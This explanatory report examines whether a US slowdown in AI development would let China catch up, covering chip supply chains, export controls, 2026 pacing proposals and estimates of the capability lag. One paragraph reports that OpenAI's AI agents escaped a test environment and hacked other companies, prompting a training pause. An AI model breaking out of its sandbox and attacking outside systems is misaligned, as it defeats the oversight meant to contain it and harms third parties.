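# How a US-led AI slowdown would affect China's position, and whether pressure on TSMC could hold China back

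## The argument about slowing down, and how AI chips are made

The usual objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would carry on, catch up and perhaps take the lead. American companies build most frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and Chinese companies are their closest rivals. A slowdown here means any deliberate reduction in how fast AI capabilities advance. It can be a pause, in which companies stop developing more capable models for a time, or pacing, in which they continue below their maximum speed.

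Politicians in both American parties make the argument. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, collected similar statements from the Republican senator Ted Cruz and from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". They also quoted technology lobbyists who cited the race with China to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The writers reject the idea of a race that America must win at all costs.

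Some people who want a slowdown accept the objection and try to answer it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the objection was "absolutely correct". His answer was export controls, government rules that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain buyers or uses. He said that by holding China back, these controls could "create a margin between us and China", and American companies could use part of that margin to make sure what they build is safe. With a two-year lead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on this. He added that the plan might be futile.

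The two-year lead was a supposition. In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the American lead at "at least several months" and treated a lead of 12 to 24 months as something that tighter controls might still secure. Losing six months would leave eighteen months of a two-year lead, but little or nothing of a lead of several months. Amodei has kept to the same combination since, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic has a financial interest here as well as convictions, since it competes with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in Stan's report *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

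### The five premises

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows:

1. The US lead is small.
2. A US slowdown would not slow China.
3. Nothing else, chip restrictions included, can hold China back.
4. China would not choose to slow down.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger that a slowdown reduces.

Therefore the United States should not slow down. This conclusion depends on all five premises, so it no longer follows if any one of them fails badly enough. The sections below test each premise.

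The size of the slowdown determines how wrong a premise must be for the objection to fail. A two-year lead would survive a six-month pause even if China never slowed. Chip restrictions would defeat the objection if they delayed Chinese developers by about as much time as the Americans give up, even if they didn't stop Chinese AI. Only new or growing effects count towards that delay, because today's lead already reflects the controls in force. Whether losing the lead would be worse than the danger of going too fast is a different kind of question. It requires weighing one harm against another, so counting chips or months can't settle it.

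Several of the premises look strong at first. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and that Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei said in December 2026 that the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low" and that the United States should not pause without it. He thought it more realistic that export controls and better security would constrain China while Beijing also limited its own development, because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power.

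Those two halves may work against each other, because restricting China's chips could make Beijing less willing to agree to slow down. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the Americans want "technological hegemony" in the field. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complained that Amodei concedes the need for Chinese cooperation while proposing to slow China down. Xiang was speaking to the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and China has an obvious interest in getting the chips, but the tension he points to is real.

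The force of the objection also depends on the sort of slowdown proposed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, one speaker repeatedly proposes a treaty with China while the other denounces a pause by America alone. The first speaker protests that almost nobody wants a pause by America alone, and quotes the activist group Pause AI, which asks for an international pause under a treaty that China signs. That is a fair reply on behalf of the treaty's supporters, but the objection still has some force against the current pacing proposals, some of which would start in the United States and other democracies before China agrees to anything. The three-step plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) begins with a commitment by Anthropic alone, and its second step involves only companies in democratic countries.

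### What compute is for

The claim that nothing can hold China back is largely about compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. AI companies first need compute for training, in which thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside a model until it performs well. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

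Companies also use compute for experiments, because researchers find better training methods by trying many of them. Anthropic therefore argues that clever algorithms cannot substitute for compute, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and discover more algorithms. The effect should grow as AI models do more of the research themselves, a process called recursive self-improvement. However, Anthropic itself has a large supply of chips, and CSIS takes seriously the possibility that a shortage of chips would push a country to look for methods that need fewer of them.

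Inference, which means running a finished model, also takes computing power. An AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more of it than a chatbot's reply does. By early 2026, demand from such agents had made computing power scarce even for American companies. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February alone and would have added more if it had had enough chips.

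These uses call for different measures of China's position. For training, CSIS argues, China's total supply of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough in one place for at least one laboratory to match the Americans. A country could do that while far behind overall, but it could then run fewer copies of its frontier model, so it would serve fewer customers and have fewer automated researchers working on the next one.

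Chinese executives have complained publicly about the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, head of the AI company DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* cites this along with a similar remark from May 2025 by Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business. Both companies have an interest in complaining because they want to buy more chips, but their remarks are hard to reconcile with the view that the controls make no difference.

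### From design to data centre

Few companies make an entire AI chip themselves, and the leading chips pass through several countries as they are made. Nvidia's Rubin processor, which the company began to bring into volume production in 2026, is a convenient example.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs roughly 90% of the GPUs used for AI worldwide, according to Hajdari, but does not manufacture them. Its engineers use electronic design automation software, which simulates a circuit, helps them balance speed against power consumption, and turns the finished design into instructions for a factory. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend chips. It is also trying to replace the American design software. CSIS considers this harder than Huawei's earlier replacement of the Android phone system, because there is little open-source code to build on.

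Nvidia sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC is the foundry for Rubin. It builds up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts each wafer into chips. Each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, is named in nanometres. A smaller number means a more advanced process, with more transistors in the same area. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre family, N3, as do the newest AI chips from Google and Amazon and many of AMD's. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC cannot increase N3 output quickly because it must first build cleanrooms to house the equipment.

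TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is a Taiwanese company based in Hsinchu, though people sometimes take it for a Chinese one. Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. China's own leading foundry is SMIC, in Shanghai. TSMC makes most of the chips behind American AI, and it has also made chips for Chinese designers, including Huawei before 2020. Washington can restrict TSMC's Chinese business because the company relies on American technology. But TSMC's plants are concentrated in Taiwan, so any war over the island would also threaten America's chip supply.

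A foundry in turn depends on its tools. The most demanding are lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit pattern on the wafer. For the finest patterns TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. SMIC has no access to EUV machines and uses the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type. By splitting one fine pattern into several coarser exposures, it reached 7-nanometre production in 2022, which CSIS says was well beyond what experts had thought possible. The extra exposures take time, and each one adds a risk of spoiling the wafer. Other essential tools come from American and Japanese firms. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the United States shares its advantage in chipmaking with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan.

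Rubin also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and placed beside the processor. Without it, most AI chips perform poorly because the processor has to wait for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. This is one reason for the worldwide memory shortage of 2026. According to Anthropic, China cannot yet make HBM at scale.

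Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a common base with very dense wiring. TSMC does much of this work, under the name CoWoS, but other firms can do it too. When Nvidia learned that the US government would grant export licences, it went to one of these firms, Amkor, to package H200 chips for China.

The packaged chip finally goes into a rack with other processors and networking equipment, in a data centre that supplies electricity and cooling. A Chinese developer can rent chips in a data centre abroad, which is known as remote access.

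A shortage at any stage of production limits total output. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 2026 N3 smartphone wafers to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin processors, but only if enough memory and packaging were also available. Because chip production depends on every stage, governments can restrict a rival at several points.

### Export controls

The United States has used most of them. It restricted China's access to some chipmaking equipment as early as 2019. The current regime dates from October 2022, when it introduced controls on both AI chips and equipment. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review article critical of the policy, calls these "sweeping, unilateral, extraterritorial export controls". Washington strengthened the chip controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank. In January 2025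 the Biden administration also capped exports of compute to most countries, but the Trump administration later withdrew the cap.

The effect of the early rules depended heavily on their wording. The 2022 controls limited the combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 with slower data exchange to bring it under the limit, and sold it to China until the US government closed the gap in 2023. Amodei told ChinaTalk that developers had meanwhile found ways to train models despite the slower connections.

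Amodei also explained there why controls on equipment matter more than controls on renting chips. An American cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer immediately, leaving the customer with only the models it has already trained. A company that owns enough chips can keep training new models, and a country that owns the machines that make chips can keep producing them.

Opponents of strict controls answer that the controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes one camp that wants to keep American technology out of other hands and another that wants to "flood the zone" with it, so that the world builds on American products. Nvidia, which profits from selling chips, argues that the fewer it sells in China, the more customers Huawei will have. Amodei granted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15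 years, but thought this almost irrelevant because he expected the decisive period to come in 2026 or 2027, or in 2030 at the latest. If he is right about the dates, the controls have to work for only a few years, but Nvidia's argument becomes much stronger if the contest lasts much longer than that.

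## What kinds of slowdown are proposed

How much China could gain from an American slowdown depends on what slows down. People use "slowing AI" to describe both a law that stops every American company from training new models and a company's decision to keep a finished model from the public. The law would give Chinese developers time to catch up, but the company's decision may not.

Proposals differ in whether they cover a single company, every American company, companies across the democratic countries, or Chinese companies as well. They also differ in whether they slow research into better methods, the training of a particular model, its release to customers, or its use after release. Slowing research or training delays the next frontier model, but slowing release doesn't necessarily do so, because the company can still use the model internally.

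The proposals also differ in how much they would slow AI development, from pacing to a full pause, and the same rule can produce either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing down, includes one such rule in its set of ideas, *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute to run models for outside customers. A 70% minimum would produce pacing, because companies could still do some research, while a 100% minimum would produce a pause, because they would have no compute left for training.

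Someone also has to enforce the slowdown. A company can enforce its own promise, but it can also drop it when a rival pulls ahead. An agreement among companies needs auditors they all trust. The US government can compel American companies to slow down, but not Chinese ones, so only an international agreement would bind both.

### The proposals of 2026

The idea goes back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about safety from them.

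The current debate began on July 28, 2026, when employees of the AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026), including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories wanted mechanisms ready for later and did not ask anyone to change speed now. The letter therefore proposed no immediate changes to research, training, release or use.

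In September, a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement with one another that outside parties could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

Amodei published his three steps the same month. In the first, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the sort of access its own employees have. This wouldn't slow development directly, but it would let outsiders check whether a company keeps later promises. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Only the third step, coordination with authoritarian governments,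 would include China. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed with the essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed. The agreement was striking because Scientific American had earlier quoted a prediction that "Elon Musk would never slow down". But endorsing an essay doesn't constrain a company until someone sets a limit.

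Amodei's November outline for legislation came closer to setting one. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and its most novel part is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next. The restriction is narrow, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. It targets recursive self-improvement. In his introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the economics blogger Noah Smith says that whether to restrain this is the biggest question in the pacing debate.

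Anthropic itself has adopted a shorter version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company will wait 14 days, and that it has delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. If six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, as he supposed, waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Both totals overstate the delay, since work with older models continues. The AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months.

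In the November essay, Amodei still rejects a general pause, calling stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But two of his principles could stop an individual company. Under one, government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as release. Under the other, a company could not train or deploy a model above a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. Models already in use could stay in use.

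The draft SAFE AI Act, sponsored by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest of the proposals in Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, to hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on what they put into development. CAISI could also require human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. It would not have to use these powers, and most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which could be too late if, as some forecast, AI research is automated within a year or two. But the commerce secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost at once.

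Two other bills deal less directly with speed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would also let the government block dangerous models.

California may try something stricter. SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 8, 2026, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) hope, "quite optimistically" in their words, that the bill could gain as much as a year. They advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, so they are not neutral, but they are frank about its weaknesses. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. It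 also exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so a company might do its research with small new models that outperform large old ones.

| Proposal | Who slows | What slows | How much | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter (July) | Open, but international | Automated AI development | Nothing yet | Open |
| Amodei's second step (September) | Companies in democratic countries | Growth in capabilities | Pacing | Companies, with government support |
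| Amodei's third step (September) | China as well | Growth in capabilities | Pacing | Governments, by agreement |
| Amodei's outline (November) | US frontier companies | Research with new models; training and release of unsafe ones | Pacing, with stops for particular models | US government and outside testers |
| Anthropic's own measures (November) | One company | Research with new models; the next training run; release | Pacing | Anthropic |
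| SAFE AI Act (draft) | US frontier companies | Growth in capabilities, or inputs to development | For CAISI to decide | Commerce Department |
| SB 27 (bill) | The largest developers | Research compute; research with new models | Pacing | California |

Chinese companies would slow down only under Amodei's third step or the kind of international scheme the employees want. The objection about China therefore applies to all the other proposals, but it is much stronger against some than others.

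### Four hard cases

A company can delay a release while its internal work continues. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. If it kept developing them at full speed, this would not be a slowdown in the sense used here, because capabilities would advance as fast as before. China would come no closer to the real frontier, though it would seem to, since outsiders mostly compare released models. Chinese developers might even lose a little, because they could not train on the outputs of a model that outsiders cannot use. But they might also win customers who would have bought the American model.

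A cap on research compute, with no cap on the compute used to serve customers, would slow AI development severely, though customers would notice little at first and companies would keep earning money from existing models. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company would spend 70% of its compute on customers and 25% on safety research that it must publish, leaving only 5% for making models more capable. China's relative position would improve if its companies kept their own pace, but the American companies would still own their chips and could return them to research if the government lifted the cap. The cap would be hard to enforce because a company could have another firm generate training data with its model and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid such purchases and give auditors extensive access.

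If only one American company stops, it loses far more than the country does. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead of the next and nine months ahead of China. If it stopped, the second lab would catch up three months later and take its place. The American lead over China would then be six months, however long the first lab stayed idle. If the company that stopped was not in the lead, China's position relative to the United States would hardly change. Anthropic's actual delay of six weeks may matter to its shareholders, but by itself it cannot shorten the American lead by more than about six weeks.

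A safety incident has also forced a stop, though no government ordered it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This counts as a slowdown because people chose to stop, even if they felt they had no alternative. As with other single-company slowdowns, China gained little if anything.

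A government order could go further than most pacing proposals by taking away a model that customers already use. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems. Developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). China could gain up to roughly the length of the halt if an order stopped training at every American company, but it might gain nothing if the order shut down one faulty model.

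### The politics in Washington

None of these bills is law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Of the three main frontier bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one.

President Trump's own statements on AI risk and regulation have varied. On September 14, two days after Amodei's first essay, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose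 any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

His administration has done more than the last remark implies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration met the leading companies in August and settled on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Hashim and colleagues add that the task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Neither measure limits how fast a company may improve its models.

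David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which leaked in October, gives some reason for suspicion. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it read like a victory for the company's business interests (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The charge fits the November plan less well. The plan's limits would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals and spare smaller companies. Amodei would also leave states free to pass stronger laws and keep companies liable for harm even when they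 comply (Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the bills' chances. Each bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

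## How far ahead the United States is

The United States is months ahead of China in released AI models, and American firms have several times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The objection's first premise, that the US lead is small, is therefore true of released models but not of computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the competition into compute, models and applications, and a country can be close behind in one and far behind in another.

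The capability lag is the number of months between a US model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. The compute gap is the AI compute available to US firms divided by that available to Chinese firms. How widely each country uses AI in its economy and armed forces is harder to quantify.

### The lag in months

Measuring the lag requires placing all models on one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index with a method borrowed from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, uses a simple version. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty.

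Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day as the time since the first American model better than the best Chinese model available that day came out. No Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024, so the lag reached 14 months. From 2023 to the end of 2025, it averaged seven months and never fell below four. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released in April, so the lag was about eight months.

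Epoch AI reported more recently, in May 2026, that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Open-weight models can be downloaded and run by anyone, while companies keep closed models on their own servers. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so the gap is a rough guide to how far China is behind.

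The US government's figures are somewhat higher. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 matched a model that Anthropic had released only four months earlier.

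Britain's AI Security Institute also found a shorter lag in cyber. It estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). This is better evidence that the lag shrank than a comparison of CAISI's two figures, because the institute tracked a group of models over time.

On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took the view that the US lead was gone. The blogger scaling01 disagreed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Kimi K3 was only one to two months behind the US frontier on a popular index from Artificial Analysis, but that index gives heavy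 weight to agents and short coding problems. The blogger's preliminary calculation put it four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, overall | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 on average since January |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
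| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| July 2026 | UK institute, quoted by Clark | Open-weight models, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4 to 5 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1 to 2 |

Four to eight months is therefore a fair estimate of the US lead in released models as of mid-2026. None of these measurements covers GPT-6, which OpenAI has released since. New official figures may not come soon, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre, now called CAISSI, has also begun reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), so readers may have more reason to question its independence.

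In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. He cited export controls, immature Chinese chips and chip software, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Nine months is his upper estimate, so it doesn't contradict the shorter lags of July.

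### Why the real lag may be longer

American companies use some of their strongest models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01. The company announced it on April 7 but gave access only to selected organisations. The public had to wait until June for a comparable model. Anyone who compared public models during those three and a half months underestimated the American lead. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks they do much less safety testing before release, which could add another month to the real lag.

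The usual measure also shows only how long ago US models were as capable as Chinese models are now. Someone planning a slowdown needs to know how long Chinese models will take to match today's best US models. That time can be much longer if the frontier has just jumped. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027, about nine to eleven months after Anthropic announced it.

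The open-weight models that were four months behind the frontier in early 2026 trailed it by eight points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI found that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an eight-point gain takes about seven months, which is longer than the four-month lag.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, or report only the benchmarks on which their models do well. V4 Pro looked only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, whereas CAISI estimated a gap of eight months. CAISI had fixed its set of tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were not public. One private test asked models to rewrite software tools in another programming language, and V4 Pro scored 44% while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 90% and 96%.

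American developers also report flattering scores for their models. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. Discounting only Chinese claims would therefore be unfair, and it is more sensible to rely on independent tests for all developers.

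Those science scores also show why percentages mislead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3% in October. Bloomberg Intelligence had put it at 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Neither figure measures how long China needs to catch up. Once the best models answer nearly every question in a test correctly, their scores bunch near the top, even if one of them is far better at harder work.

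Finally, an average hides differences between tasks. A week after Kimi K3 was announced, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models in cyber. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

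But Kimi K3 matched the best public American model at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. This skill speeds up AI research itself, as scaling01 points out. So the fact that China is far behind in cyber should be less reassuring to anyone worried that it will automate its AI research first.

### The compute gap

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese firms can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. An H100-equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100, a unit used to add up different chips. One researcher counted chips from every known source, and another worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and serving. It is reassuring that they worked separately and both arrived at roughly 2.8 million, but they claim to be right only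 to within a factor of ten.

Remotely accessed chips are the largest and least certain part of the 2.8 million. Chinese firms rent about 1.03 million chips abroad, which leaves around 1.8 million in China. ChinaTalk puts the world total at 20 million. If American firms could use every chip that Chinese firms don't, the compute gap would be about 6 to 1 if the rented chips count as China's, and about 10 to 1 if they don't. If China really had 4.8 million chips, the ratio would fall to about 3 to 1. All three ratios overstate the US lead, because other countries use some of the remaining chips.

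The published ratios fall mostly within the same range:

- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1.
- Astral Codex Ten puts it at 10 to 1.
- RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total compute capacity and China 12%, or a little over 6 to 1.
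- The AI Futures Project estimated 75% and 15% for 2024, or 5 to 1.

The estimates disagree partly because their dates differ, and both countries have bought many chips since 2024. The rest of the disagreement depends largely on whether an estimate counts the chips a country has installed or the chips its firms can use. A comparison of what developers can do today should include the chips that Chinese firms rent in China's total, even though suppliers could cut off access. That supports the lower estimates of the US lead.

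Counting in H100-equivalents can also mislead, because the unit reflects only a chip's peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but plenty of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, so the unit understates how many customers China can serve. It may also overstate China's position, because outsiders don't know whether Huawei's chips perform as well as specified.

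### Why so many more chips give so short a lead

A compute lead of six to one or more doesn't imply a lead of years, partly because American chips are divided among several companies. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. Parrack now estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that the American lab's advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally good models.

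Companies also divide their chips among several uses, and RAND notes that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. CSIS thought China had enough chips for a single training run on the scale of xAI's Memphis data centre, which had about 100,000 GPUs. ChinaTalk is more doubtful about how many of China's chips are suitable. Smuggled chips come without Nvidia's technical support, and ChinaTalk thinks communication delays rule out rented chips for large training runs, although a reader questioned this.

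The lead is even smaller when measured in time, because compute is growing quickly. If a leading lab triples its compute every year, a rival with 3.5 times less compute is only about 14 months behind in chips. The rival can match an old American model sooner than that if researchers meanwhile find methods that need less compute for the same result.

The follower doesn't have to discover everything itself. The AI Futures Project argues that ideas leak constantly between companies and countries, through published papers, model documentation and researchers who change jobs. Even talking to a model reveals something about how it works. Chinese developers also learn by distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another committee, attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants to restrict Chinese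 AI, which may color its assessment, but it is hard to dispute that developing a capability is easier once someone else has shown that it is possible and roughly how to achieve it.

Using these arguments, the AI Futures Project forecast in 2025 that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028, despite having a fifth of America's compute. The gaps measured in mid-2026 are close to this or slightly longer.

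### Could China pool its chips?

If what matters is the compute in the largest project, China could catch up without any more chips by combining those it has in one project. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, China holds 15% of the world's advanced chips and, from 2026, gathers two-thirds of them, or 10% of the world total, into a single national effort. American chips stay scattered, and the leading company has 15 to 20% of the world total. The United States still keeps a modest lead in compute, although the scenario's assumptions favour China.

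There is little sign that China has done this. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, November 2026) describes "a rotating cast of dozens" of strong developers rather than a national champion. The models in the table above fit that description, since DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each produced a leading Chinese model within about three months. According to CAISI, Z.ai also listed its shares in Hong Kong in January and plans to list in Shanghai to raise more capital. Those listings would be surprising if the state were about to take over its chips.

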